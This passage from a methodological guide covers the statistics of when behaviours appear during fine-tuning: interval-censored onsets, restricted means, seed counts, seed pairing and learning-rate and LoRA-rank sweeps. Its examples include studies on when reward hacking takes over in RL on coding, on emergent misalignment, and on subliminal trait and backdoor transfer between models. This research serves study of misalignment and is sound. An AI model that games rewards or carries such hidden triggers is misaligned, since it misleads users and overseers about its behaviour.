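With spaced checkpoints the researchers know only the intervals in the last column of the table. Some of these overlap, so it is unclear how many runs had changed by step 125. Turnbull's estimator handles this by dividing training at every interval endpoint and giving each piece $j$ a probability $p_j$. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) sets out the procedure, which starts from equal probabilities and repeats the update

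$$p_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,j\in J_i}\frac{p_j}{\sum_{r\in J_i}p_r},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs and $J_i$ is the set of pieces in which run $i$ could have changed. Each run has one vote, which it divides among its possible pieces in proportion to their current probabilities.

Only seed 4's vote is split between two pieces, steps 100–125 and steps 125–150. The split starts at half each. Seeds 2 and 3 each add a full vote to the earlier piece and seed 5 adds one to the later, so the totals are 2.5 and 1.5. The next round therefore puts 62.5% of seed 4's vote in the earlier piece, and over further rounds this share settles at two thirds. The earlier piece ends with (2 + 2/3)/8 = 1/3 of the probability and the later with 1/6. Steps 50–100 and 150–200 get 1/8 each, and the remaining 1/4 lies beyond step 300.

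The estimated share of unchanged runs at step 125 is 54%, compared with a true 50%. As *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) explains, the data determine how much probability falls in each interval but not how it is spread within the interval. So at step 110, the unchanged share could be anywhere from 54% to 87.5%.

### The restricted mean

The restricted mean averages min(onset, horizon) over all runs, so a run that hasn't changed by the horizon is given the horizon as its onset time. For the eight seeds this is (720 + 300 + 300)/8 = 165 steps, 45 more than the average of the successful runs.

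The restricted mean also equals the area under the survival curve up to the horizon, so it can still be calculated when a run ends early. If seed 8 crashes at step 125, the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve is 153 steps. Treating the crash as an onset would give 143, and dropping the run would give 146.

An unrestricted mean would need an assumption about what happens after training stops. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (Li, 2026) studies how long training takes to leave a region of the weights, and shows that an unrestricted mean requires an upper limit on the expected remaining time of every run that hasn't left yet. If two seeds would never change however long they trained, the mean onset time would be infinite.

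Interval-censored onsets make the restricted mean uncertain too. It is 154 if the Turnbull probabilities are placed at the left ends of their intervals and 179 if they are placed at the right ends. A common shortcut is to treat each onset as the middle of its interval, as Baherwani and colleagues did for the Pythia models. That gives 167 here, close to the true 165. Dating each onset to the first checkpoint that shows the behaviour gives 181. Iijima, Momozaki and Ando (2025) compared the three approaches on simulated clinical trials in *On window mean survival time with interval-censored data*. Midpoints were about as accurate as Turnbull's method, and right endpoints were generally worse. Their trials had at least 100 patients, so the result is only a rough guide for eight seeds.

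Any report of a restricted mean should state the horizon and how many runs changed. A value of 165 could also come from eight runs that all changed near step 165, which would be a very different finding.

### A restricted mean over 50,000 epochs

In their main experiment, Hampton and colleagues compared an ordinary small transformer with a modified one that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length and starts with wave-like number features. They trained both on five random train-test splits, with five model seeds per split. They dated grokking to the first checkpoint with test accuracy above 95%, using checkpoints spaced 200 epochs apart.

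Among one-layer models, all 25 modified runs grokked, after 768 epochs on average. Only 8 of the 25 ordinary runs grokked, after 37,350 epochs on average, and the other 17 had not grokked by epoch 50,000. Counting each of those 17 as 50,000 gives the ordinary runs a restricted mean of 45,952 epochs, which is 45,184 more than the modified runs. Comparing only the runs that grokked gives a difference of about 36,600. Even the larger difference is a minimum for these runs, because the 17 would have taken more than 50,000 epochs or never grokked.

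The 25 matched comparisons are not independent, because five of them share each data division and five share each seed. The average advantage ranged from 37,360 epochs on one division to 48,960 on another. Hampton and colleagues therefore used a crossed bootstrap. They drew five divisions at random from the original five, allowing repeats, did the same for the seeds, and averaged the advantage over the resulting 5 × 5 grid. Over 20,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages ranged from 39,480 to 49,128 epochs. This method accounts for variation between divisions and between seeds, whereas resampling the 25 comparisons individually would treat runs on the same data as separate evidence.

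But 20,000 repetitions don't make up for having only five divisions and five seeds. Drawing five items from five with replacement gives only 126 different samples, so there are fewer than 16,000 distinct combinations of divisions and seeds. This hardly matters here because the advantage is so large, but it would matter for a small one.

All 50 two-layer runs grokked, but 22 of the 25 ordinary ones and 7 of the 25 modified ones later fell back to 95% or below at some checkpoint. The modified models grokked earlier and fell back less often, yet fewer of them finished above the threshold (20, compared with 23 ordinary models). Estimates of first onset don't capture these later changes, so if a behaviour can disappear again, researchers need to report the final rate as well as the onset.

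### SimHack and the runs assigned to the final step

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before any training is run, when reward hacking will take over. They study reinforcement learning on coding problems, where training reinforces the model's attempts that score well. They define onset, $t_{50}$, as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks. Repeated runs of the same recipe reach onset at different steps, so they predict a distribution of onsets.

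SimHack simulates the model's behaviour without simulating its weights. For each coding problem it keeps three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of attempts $B_t$ from these probabilities $S_t$ and updates them by a rule of the form

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, $\beta$ adds new ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A hack on one problem can therefore make hacking likelier on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the rule to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then simulated eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model 100 times each.

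They trained ten real runs of every target recipe and repeatedly split them into two sets of five, holding one set out. On average, SimHack's median onset differed from the held-out median by 11.3%, while the median of the other five real runs differed from it by 23.5%. The gap between the two real sets also shows how imprecise a median from five runs can be. At the 20th percentile, which matters more to someone who wants to stop before most runs start hacking, SimHack was only slightly closer to the held-out runs than the other five real runs were.

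Deng and colleagues assign runs that never reach $t_{50}$ to the final step, $T$. This is correct for a restricted mean. It doesn't affect the median if fewer than half of the runs are censored, because the median depends only on the order of the onsets and the censored runs come last either way. If more than half are censored, the median becomes $T$, as if the typical run began hacking just as training ended. The true median could be much later, or might not exist.

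One of the eight recipes probably shows this. Both methods have zero error for it at the median and at the 20th percentile, as would happen if nearly all the real and simulated runs ended at $T$. Correctly predicting that hacking won't take over within the run is a success, but it doesn't test whether SimHack can predict when an onset happens. Without that recipe, SimHack still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method.

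### Why averaged curves mislead

Plots often show the average behaviour rate across seeds at each step. Suppose every repeat of the invented run has the same steep curve, 26 steps wide, but the midpoints vary with a standard deviation of 30 steps. The rise of a single run is spread around its midpoint with a standard deviation of about 10.9 steps. Combining the two gives the width of the average curve:

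$$W_{\text{mean}} \approx 2.56\sqrt{30^2 + 10.9^2} \approx 82 \text{ steps}.$$

The rise in the average is more than three times as wide as the rise in any single run. The average climbs by at most 0.36 percentage points per step, while each run climbs by 1.2.

Psychologists have long known that averaging can make sudden changes look gradual. *Slow or sudden*, a 2022 review of research on animal learning, traces the warning to the 1930s. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but at different times. Their average curve rose gradually throughout the experiment. Adding a shaded band for the variation between runs doesn't fix the problem, because differences in timing distort the apparent spread as well as the average, as Milekovic and Mehring (2016) show for recordings of brain activity in *Variance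 Based Measure for Optimization of Parametric Realignment Algorithms*.

An average also mixes how many runs changed with how much they changed. Zhao and colleagues studied a counting task in which mean accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because a smaller share of models succeeded, even though the successful models kept improving.

### Aligning runs at their onset

The usual remedy is to shift each curve so that its onset falls at step zero, then average the curves. Smith and Ell did this with people learning to sort images by a rule. Accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points between one block of six trials and the next, a jump that the ordinary average hides.

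Aligning runs by onset can also create a jump from noise. Suppose a model's true rate stays at 15%, and we sample 50 answers at each checkpoint and date onset to the first of two consecutive checkpoints at or above 15.5%. The checkpoint before onset must be below the threshold, or onset would have been earlier, and readings below the threshold average 11%. The two checkpoints that define onset must be at or above it, and those readings average 19%. Across many runs, the aligned plot shows an 8-point jump even though the model never changed. With 400 answers per checkpoint, the false jump shrinks to about 3 points.

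Smith and Ell checked for this bias by simulating learners with known accuracy before and after the change and aligning them in the same way. The bias was negligible in their data because people who were guessing almost never met the criterion by luck. When a behaviour rate rises only slightly, runs can more easily meet the criterion by chance, so the bias may not be negligible.

An easier safeguard in fine-tuning experiments is to split the answers at each checkpoint at random, use one half to date the onset, and plot only the other half. Luck in the first half then can't raise or lower the plotted rates, and a model whose behaviour never changes gives a flat line. Using only half the answers makes the onset dates somewhat less precise, which slightly blurs a real jump. Researchers should also report how many runs had no onset to align.

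### How many seeds are enough

If a recipe produces the transition with probability $q$, all $n$ runs show it with probability $q^n$. The 95% lower bound on $q$ is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time, which is $0.05^{1/n}$. The last column below gives the 95% margin on the average onset, assuming onsets are normally distributed and the measured standard deviation is 30 steps.

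| Runs, all showing the transition | Lower bound on its probability | Margin on average onset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | ±270 steps |
| 3 | 0.37 | ±75 steps |
| 5 | 0.55 | ±37 steps |
| 10 | 0.74 | ±21 steps |
| 20 | 0.86 | ±14 steps |
| 30 | 0.90 | ±11 steps |

A recipe that fails more often than it works can still succeed in three runs out of three. Researchers need 29 successes in a row to show that a transition occurs at least 90% of the time. Three runs without the behaviour are also weak reassurance, because they can't rule out that the recipe produces it 63% of the time.

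*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports such limits for its claims about "100% of runs". For ten out of ten runs, it gives an interval from 69.2% to 100%. This is slightly wider than the table implies because the paper divides the 5% between the two ends. The same method gives 35% to 97% for the six out of eight runs in the invented example.

Ten runs are a reasonable minimum for claiming when a transition usually happens, and even then the uncertainty in the average onset spans most of the transition's width.

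A bootstrap doesn't avoid these limits. With three seeds, one resample in 27 consists entirely of the lowest value, and one in 27 of the highest. Both shares exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts from each end, so the interval runs from the smallest observation to the largest. If onsets are distributed symmetrically, this range contains the true average only about 75% of the time. The bootstrap is even less informative about the probability of a transition. If all three runs change, every resample contains three successes, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Li, who had three or four training seeds per network, therefore calls the bootstrap ranges descriptive and doesn't use them as tests of significance.

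Resampling answers instead of runs can hide how few runs there are. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment that grows out of reward hacking, pooled evaluation scores across runs for its main error bars and acknowledges that this can understate the variation between runs. It therefore repeats the comparisons with one score per run, using a permutation test, which measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With five runs in each of two conditions, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The paper's main comparisons reach that minimum. With three runs per condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the minimum is 0.10 and no result could be significant at the 5% level.

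### When pairing by seed helps

Sharing seeds between two conditions cancels the part of the seed's effect that they have in common, so fewer runs may be enough. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, expresses the saving through the correlation $\rho$ between the paired outcomes. If both conditions have standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the difference estimated from $n$ pairs is

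$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

Researchers need about 17 unpaired runs per condition to detect a 30-step shift in onset 80% of the time when onsets have a standard deviation of 30 steps. If the runs are paired and onsets within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, they need about ten pairs.

Sharma tested this on a simulated economy with 22 seeds, comparing learned tax policies with and without a basic income. Correlations between the paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the interval for the change in wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Sharma suggests that the seed determined which of a few tax regimes the simulation settled into, and that adding a basic income rarely changed the regime. Pairing would work equally well in fine-tuning if the seed determined whether a run changed early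 or late and the new setting shifted every run's onset by a similar amount.

Pairing runs by seed reduces the variance of the estimated difference only if their onset times are positively correlated. That has to be checked, particularly in a sweep over adapter rank, where runs with the same seed number may not start from the same values. With no correlation, pairing leaves the variance unchanged but widens the confidence interval in small samples. Five pairs give five differences from which to estimate the spread, while two separate groups of five give ten values, so the paired interval is typically about 20% wider. With a negative correlation, pairing increases the variance itself.

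Censoring weakens pairing further. If one run of a pair changes at step 110 and the other hasn't changed by step 300, we know only that the difference is at least 190 steps. If neither changes, the restricted difference is zero, although one onset might have come much later than the other. A permutation test on pairs can only swap the two labels within each pair, so it needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level.

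## Learning rate and adapter rank

Repeating a run with new seeds measures how much the onset varies by chance under one recipe, but doesn't test whether the transition depends on the recipe's settings. The learning rate is the first setting to vary, because it determines how much the model can change during a run.

Suppose that the invented run used a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and that the behaviour depends only on how far the weights have moved. Halving the rate then doubles the number of steps the behaviour takes to start changing and to finish changing.

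| Learning rate | Midpoint of the rise | Width of the rise | Behaviour rate at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | step 480 | 105 steps | 1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | step 240 | 53 steps | 30% |
| 10⁻⁴ | step 120 | 26 steps | 30% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | step 60 | 13 steps | 30% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | step 30 | 7 steps | 30% |

All five models go through the same states in the same order. But a team that trained only at the lowest rate would report no change, because the run ends long before the change, which would need about 600 steps to complete. A team that used 5 × 10⁻⁵ would see a rise lasting almost a fifth of the run, and one that used 4 × 10⁻⁴ would probably see a jump between two checkpoints. A flat curve at one learning rate is therefore like a right-censored run.

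A very high learning rate breaks the model, so researchers can't use one just to make sure the change appears. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on mathematics with LoRA. Its accuracy rose from 9% at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 20% at 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, then fell to 1.5% at 3.6 × 10⁻³. A broken model also gives few coherent answers, so a judge's rules may exclude most of what it writes. A sweep has to cover the range between rates too low to produce the change and rates that break the model.

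### Three horizontal axes

Researchers can plot the behaviour rate against the step number, the cumulative learning rate or the training loss. The cumulative learning rate after step $t$ is

$$S_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \eta_s,$$

where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at step $s$. It is a rough measure of distance because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradients. Each weight moves by about the learning rate at every step, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, points out. $S_t$ is therefore roughly the farthest any one weight can have travelled. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign travels much less.

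With a single constant learning rate, the cumulative rate is the step number multiplied by a constant, so plots on the first two axes differ only in scale. Runs at several rates can show which of the two quantities onset depends on. A plot of log onset against log learning rate has a slope of −1 if onset depends on the cumulative rate and zero if it depends on the number of steps. Over the 16-fold range in the table, onset would differ 16-fold in the first case and not at all in the second. A few seeds at each rate would be enough to distinguish these cases, even if onsets varied by a quarter from seed to seed.

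If onsets line up when plotted against cumulative learning rate, this suggests that runs at different rates follow much the same path at different speeds. An onset reported at "step 200" in a paper's abstract would then depend on the chosen rate. It is more surprising if the onsets line up when plotted against steps, because the timing may then depend on how many examples the model has seen, or even which ones. If all the runs used the same data order, a particular batch might have triggered the change, which researchers can test by reshuffling the data.

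If the behaviour begins at the same training loss in different runs, that suggests it appears once the model has learned a certain amount of its narrow task. Zhang and colleagues have the best evidence of this kind for emergent misalignment. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several schedules and two learning rates, and found no run that was substantially better aligned than another with a higher loss. On 320 harmful prompts, the correlation between loss and average alignment score was 0.84, so runs that had learned the advice better were also more misaligned. On 200 everyday questions it was only 0.51, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. They compared scores across runs but did not date onsets, so the result supports comparing runs by loss without showing that onsets occur at the same loss.

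Once loss stops falling, it is a poor x-axis for plotting behavioural change. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained models on number sequences written by another model that had been told to love cats. The models stopped improving on unseen sequences within a few passes through 10,000 training sequences, but their preference for cats kept rising slowly for 40 passes. Plotted against held-out loss, much of that slow rise would show as a near-vertical line.

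Cumulative learning rates are comparable only between runs with the same optimiser and adapter settings. Feng and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 for plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale its steps, and 0.0002 for a version of Adam. In the mathematics experiment, the best learning rate for ordinary LoRA rose from 2 × 10⁻⁴ with batches of 16 to 1.1 × 10⁻³ with batches of 128. The larger batches need an eighth as many steps to cover the same data, so the two best settings differ almost sixfold in learning rate but only by a factor of about 1.4 in cumulative learning rate.

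### How rank, alpha and learning rate combine

A LoRA adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to a frozen weight matrix, so the same learning rate can produce updates of very different sizes depending on the rank $r$ and the scaling factor $\alpha$. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the best learning rate should change with rank. They use $\alpha$ for the whole multiplier in front of $BA$. We call that multiplier $m = \alpha/r$ and keep $\alpha$ for the scaling factor.

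Their argument replaces Adam with a simpler rule that moves every trainable weight by exactly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. Let $n$ be the width of the frozen matrix and $z$ the layer's input, a list of $n$ numbers of ordinary size. $A$ starts with random entries of variance $1/n$, and $B$ starts at zero.

1. A step moves each entry of $A$ by $\eta$. The signs of these moves match the input, so the $n$ contributions add up, and each entry of $Az$ changes by about $\eta n$.
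2. The same step moves each entry of $B$ by $\eta$. Each output of the adapter combines $r$ entries of $Az$, so it changes by about $m r \eta$ times the size of those entries.
3. The entries of $Az$ start near 1 and reach about $\eta n$ once $A$ has moved. The output therefore changes by about $m r \eta$ or $m r n \eta^2$ per step, whichever is larger.

Training works best when this change neither vanishes nor blows up as the model and adapter get larger. Setting $m r n \eta^2$ to a constant gives the best learning rate $\eta^*$:

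$$\eta^* \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,m\,r}}.$$

If $m = 1$, which means setting $\alpha$ equal to the rank, the best rate falls as $r^{-1/2}$. If $m = 1/r$, which means keeping $\alpha$ at 1 for every rank, the two $r$'s cancel and the best rate doesn't depend on rank. The same holds for any other fixed $\alpha$. (With the opposite initialisation, in which $B$ is random and $A$ is zero, the best rate doesn't depend on rank even when $m = 1$.)

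For ranks 1 and 32 with $m = 1$, the best learning rates differ by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7. If rank 32 works best at 2 × 10⁻⁴, rank 1 should work best near 1.1 × 10⁻³. Using 2 × 10⁻⁴ for both would train the rank-1 adapter at less than a fifth of its best rate. With a fixed $\alpha$, the same rate should suit both.

Experiments on several models broadly support the rule. With $m = 1$, quadrupling the rank usually halved the best learning rate, although one model had the same best rate at ranks 16 and 64. With $m = 1/r$, the best rates typically stayed within a factor of two of each other across ranks. Thinking Machines similarly found that, with $\alpha = 32$, the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, and that the loss curves for different ranks were almost indistinguishable early in training. They explain this by treating the update as an average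 of $r$ terms with the same expected value, which means the expected update doesn't depend on $r$.

The rule is least reliable at rank 1 because its derivation assumes that both the rank and the width are large. "Best" here means the lowest training loss, and neither study measured when a behaviour appears.

The rule does show how a rank comparison could go wrong. Suppose that the invented run used rank 32 with $m = 1$, and that the behaviour appears when the adapter's contribution to the layer reaches a certain size. If the weights keep moving in the same direction, that contribution grows roughly as $m r n (\eta t)^2$ after $t$ steps. At the same learning rate, a rank-1 adapter would take 5.7 times as many steps to reach that size. Its midpoint would fall near step 680, but the run ends at step 300. The researchers would see a transition at rank 32 and none at rank 1, and might conclude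 that a rank-1 adapter lacks the capacity for the behaviour.

Raising $\alpha$ has a slightly different effect from raising the learning rate. Thinking Machines shows that the starting size of $A$, the learning rate of $B$ and $\alpha$ together determine how fast the model changes at first. The number of steps $A$ needs to change substantially depends on its starting size divided by its learning rate. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore speeds up only the model's initial change, while doubling the learning rate of both matrices also makes $A$ change substantially in fewer steps. In a model 5,120 wide, the entries of $A$ start at around 0.01, so $A$ needs about 100 steps to change substantially at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and about 1,000 at 10⁻⁵. In a 300-step run at the lower rate, nearly all the learning happens in $B$.

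This also affects the common rule of thumb that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that ratio with $\alpha = 32$. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) attributes the need for high learning rates to $\alpha$ being too small. In its experiments at the learning rate typical of full fine-tuning, the best $\alpha$ was at least 256 in all four settings tested, and it depended on the rank.

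A learning rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives $\alpha$, the rank and the scaling rule. Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 adapters with $\alpha = 64$, which gave a multiplier of 2. Askin and colleagues used the same rank and $\alpha$, but their multiplier was about 11 because they used rank-stabilised LoRA, which divides $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$.

Rao and colleagues used two configurations to see whether a larger adapter changes how misalignment develops. One had rank 1, $\alpha = 256$ and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The other had rank 32, $\alpha = 64$ and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, and it adapted more of the model's matrices. They saw similar patterns in both, which suggests that the patterns don't depend on one exact configuration. But four settings changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rank, and opposing effects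 could have cancelled out.

### Subliminal learning at one rate and at many

Two studies of subliminal learning show how much a shared learning rate can distort a result. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through unrelated data. For example, the researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard answers that contain anything else and fine-tune the student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about cats, but it may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

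Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how this depends on adapter rank. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences for three passes, with $\alpha$ equal to the rank and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. They generally repeated their experiments with six separately generated datasets. Before training, the model named cats 9.5% of the time.

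| Rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming cats (%, rounded) | 15 | 11 | 19 | 39 | 30 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Transfer mostly rose with adapter rank until it peaked at rank 8, then fell. For other animals, transfer peaked at higher ranks, and full fine-tuning produced no transfer. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

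With $\alpha$ equal to the rank, however, the best learning rate should fall as rank grows, and a rank-1 adapter should need almost three times the rate of a rank-8 one. In November 2026, Feng and colleagues tested whether this explained the weak transfer at low ranks. They used the same model, with three seeds and 10,000 sequences from a dataset another team had released. At the shared rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, they reproduced the rise and fall in transfer as rank increased. When they swept the learning rate separately for each rank and took the best one, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank increased.

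The contrast was starker with 25,800 sequences, where a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. They found the same decline from rank 1 to rank 256 for owls, dogs and dolphins. For that comparison they used one seed per setting and counted how often a student mentioned the animal in answers to everyday questions.

The left half of the original curve thus resulted from the learning rate. The decline in the right half was real for datasets of this size, since transfer at rank 256 was weak at every learning rate tested. With 500,000 sequences, however, transfer was strong and nearly flat across ranks. Full fine-tuning on that many sequences also transferred the trait, so LoRA is not necessary for subliminal learning.

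The evidence is weaker on seeds. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation in transfer came from the seed used to generate the dataset, and much less from the training seed. The direct comparison used the same released dataset for all three seeds, so its error bars leave out the larger source of variation. The similar result on freshly generated data for four animals makes it unlikely that one odd dataset produced the trend.

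### Choosing the rate by held-out loss

A more serious objection is that Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate by looking at the outcome. At each rank, they reported the rate whose student showed the trait most strongly, after excluding rates at which fewer than 90% of the student's answers were normal prose. This is a fair way to find out whether a rank can transfer the trait at all, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone tuned the model for its training task.

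They therefore repeated the analysis with one seed, choosing each rank's learning rate by its loss on held-out number sequences. For cats and dolphins, transfer still fell as rank grew. For owls and dogs, it stayed low at every rank, because the learning rates with the lowest held-out loss were below the range in which the trait transfers.

The rise at low ranks did not return under either rule, so the correction to the earlier study holds up. The claim that low ranks transfer traits more strongly is narrower, because it describes what the adapters can do across the rates tested. For two of the four animals, someone who chose the rate by held-out loss would hardly have seen the effect.

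The same check gave a clearer result for phantom transfer. In this setup, the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing numbers, and the researchers remove any answer that refers to the target, such as Catholicism. Choosing the learning rate by held-out loss gave mostly the same curves as choosing it by transfer, and every LoRA rank transferred the preference more strongly than full fine-tuning did.

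The lowest rank doesn't always transfer best, even when the learning rate is tuned. Feng and colleagues also tested a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made the teacher answer in French when a question contained a woman's name. With the learning rate tuned at each rank, transfer was strongest at ranks 3 to 8 and weaker at ranks 1 and 2. Adapters of rank 1 and 2 may have been too small to learn the backdoor fully, though transfer was still rising when training ended. Full fine-tuning never transferred the backdoor, even though its training loss was as low as the LoRA students'. Loss may therefore predict behaviour well within one training recipe but not across different recipes.

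The rank comparisons in both studies show that a sweep over rank at one learning rate can produce a pattern that has little to do with rank. They used only finished models, so they don't show whether rank or learning rate changes when the behaviour begins.

### Ten adapter methods at their best rates

Comparisons of training methods have the same problem. Lee and colleagues re-evaluated nine published variants of LoRA, most of which had been reported to clearly outperform the original. They swept the learning rate for each method and averaged three runs per setting. With a suitable rate for each method, the best scores were within 1 to 2% of each other. On mathematics with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other, although their best learning rates differed by a factor of ten or more.

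The one-billion-parameter model shows how a single rate can pick the winner. PiSSA is a variant that starts the adapter from the main components of the original weights. With batches of 64, it compared with ordinary LoRA as follows:

| Learning rate | LoRA accuracy | PiSSA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8% | 15.5% |

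PiSSA does better at the first two rates and worse at the last two, so a paper that used only one of these rates could report either result, depending on the rate. When each method is run at its own best rate, the difference is 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues also examined 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants. Of these, 46 used a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

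These experiments measured accuracy on the trained task, where all methods reach nearly the same maximum when well tuned. A side effect such as misalignment has no such maximum, so it may differ between methods even after tuning. In subliminal learning, the differences between ranks remained after tuning and sometimes grew.

### Designing a sweep

Learning rates act multiplicatively, so a grid should space them by a constant factor. Chen and colleagues doubled the rate from one setting to the next, and Lee and colleagues used four values for every factor of ten. An evenly spaced grid of five rates from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ would put four of them above 10⁻⁴ and leave a nearly fivefold gap between the lowest two. Onset in the invented run moves by hundreds of steps within that gap.

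If the best learning rate tested is at the edge of the grid, the true best may lie outside it. Feng and colleagues extended their grids when this happened, and they list three cases in one experiment where the chosen rate was still at an edge. In a study of onset, researchers should also extend the grid downwards until the change no longer happens before the run ends and upwards until the model breaks, or say that they didn't reach those limits.

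Runs at lower learning rates need more steps to match the cumulative learning rate of runs at higher rates, which makes them comparable. But a longer run must either repeat its data or use more of it, and the two can give different results. In the subliminal learning experiments, high-rank students that saw 10,000 sequences 40 times acquired less of the trait than students that saw 25,800 different sequences twice. Researchers who lengthen runs therefore also need to report the number of passes over the data.

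Changing one hyperparameter at a time takes less compute than training every combination, but it can miss the combinations that matter. Suppose a team starts from rank 8 and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, tries ten ranks at that rate, and then tries six rates at rank 8. This covers 15 combinations, while the full grid has 60. But the 15 would never include rank 1 at a higher rate, so the team would find the same misleading rise and fall. As a compromise, the team could use the $r^{-1/2}$ scaling rule to predict the best rate for each rank, then test that rate, half of it and double it, for a total of 30 combinations. At the lowest ranks, where the rule is weakest, a wider range of rates would be safer.

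Each combination, or cell, also needs several seeds. Using the same list of seeds in every cell allows paired comparisons between learning rates, but not reliably between ranks. The seeds should also vary whatever affects the results most. In subliminal learning, that means generating new datasets as well as retraining on the same one. Thirty cells with one seed each are better for finding where the behaviour occurs, while three cells with ten seeds each are better for estimating onset. A team can do the wide search first and then repeat a few cells that it chose in advance.

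If the team wants to learn whether ordinary fine-tuning produces a transition, it should choose those cells by held-out loss on the narrow task, before anyone looks at the behaviour. To learn whether any reasonable setting produces one, it has to search for settings that produce a transition and then confirm what it finds with new seeds.

### The sharpest curve in the grid

Papers often show one training curve as representative, and choosing the clearest can make the change look more sudden than it was. Suppose a team runs 20 cells that all have the invented run's true width of 26 steps. With 400 answers per checkpoint, the measured widths have a standard error of about 5.5 steps. The narrowest of the 20 measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true width, so the sharpest curve would appear to be about 16 steps wide. With 50 answers per checkpoint, the standard error is about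 16 steps, and the sharpest curve would usually look instantaneous.

Zhang and colleagues' search for exceptions to the link between loss and misalignment shows this bias in real data. They recorded the largest amount by which any run outscored another run with a higher loss. With 24 questions, this gap was between 10 and 19 points out of 100, which could have been mistaken for a real exception. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and about 4 points.

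The sharpest curve also tends to come from the run with the highest learning rate. In the first table above, the width falls from 105 steps to 7 as the rate increases, although the underlying change is the same. Dividing the width by the midpoint removes this effect when the learning rate is constant within each run, since the ratio is 0.22 in every row.

Rerunning only the best combination with new seeds reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Feng and colleagues did this when they tested whether penalties on large weights strengthen transfer in high-rank adapters. They ran six combinations of learning rate and penalty strength with one seed each, then added two seeds to the best one and averaged all three runs. If the six combinations were equally good, the best first run would be about 1.27 standard deviations too high on average, and the three-run average would still be about 0.42 too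 high. This bias is far too small to explain their result, since transfer at rank 128 went from almost nothing to around 80% in the students they examined in detail. But it could fully explain a shift of a few steps in onset.

The remedy is to use the first run only to choose the cell, and to report the runs with new seeds separately. Sampling new answers from the same checkpoints is not enough, because the result still depends on the luck of the original seed. Publishing the results for every cell also helps, because readers can then apply a different selection rule. Feng and colleagues do this for their four-animal experiment, giving the transfer rate and held-out loss for each combination of rank and learning rate.

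## Warmup, decay and the length of the run

The learning-rate comparisons above mostly treated the rate as constant within each run, but in many fine-tuning runs it rises during warmup and falls afterwards. Some steps therefore change the weights much more than others. A behaviour may appear late because the early steps were small, or stop increasing because the later steps were small.

### The invented run under different schedules

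Assume that the behaviour in the invented run depends only on the cumulative learning rate. We can measure that sum, $S_t$, in peak-rate steps, the number of steps at the peak rate $\eta_{\max}$ that would give the same total:

$$Z(t) = \frac{S_t}{\eta_{\max}}.$$

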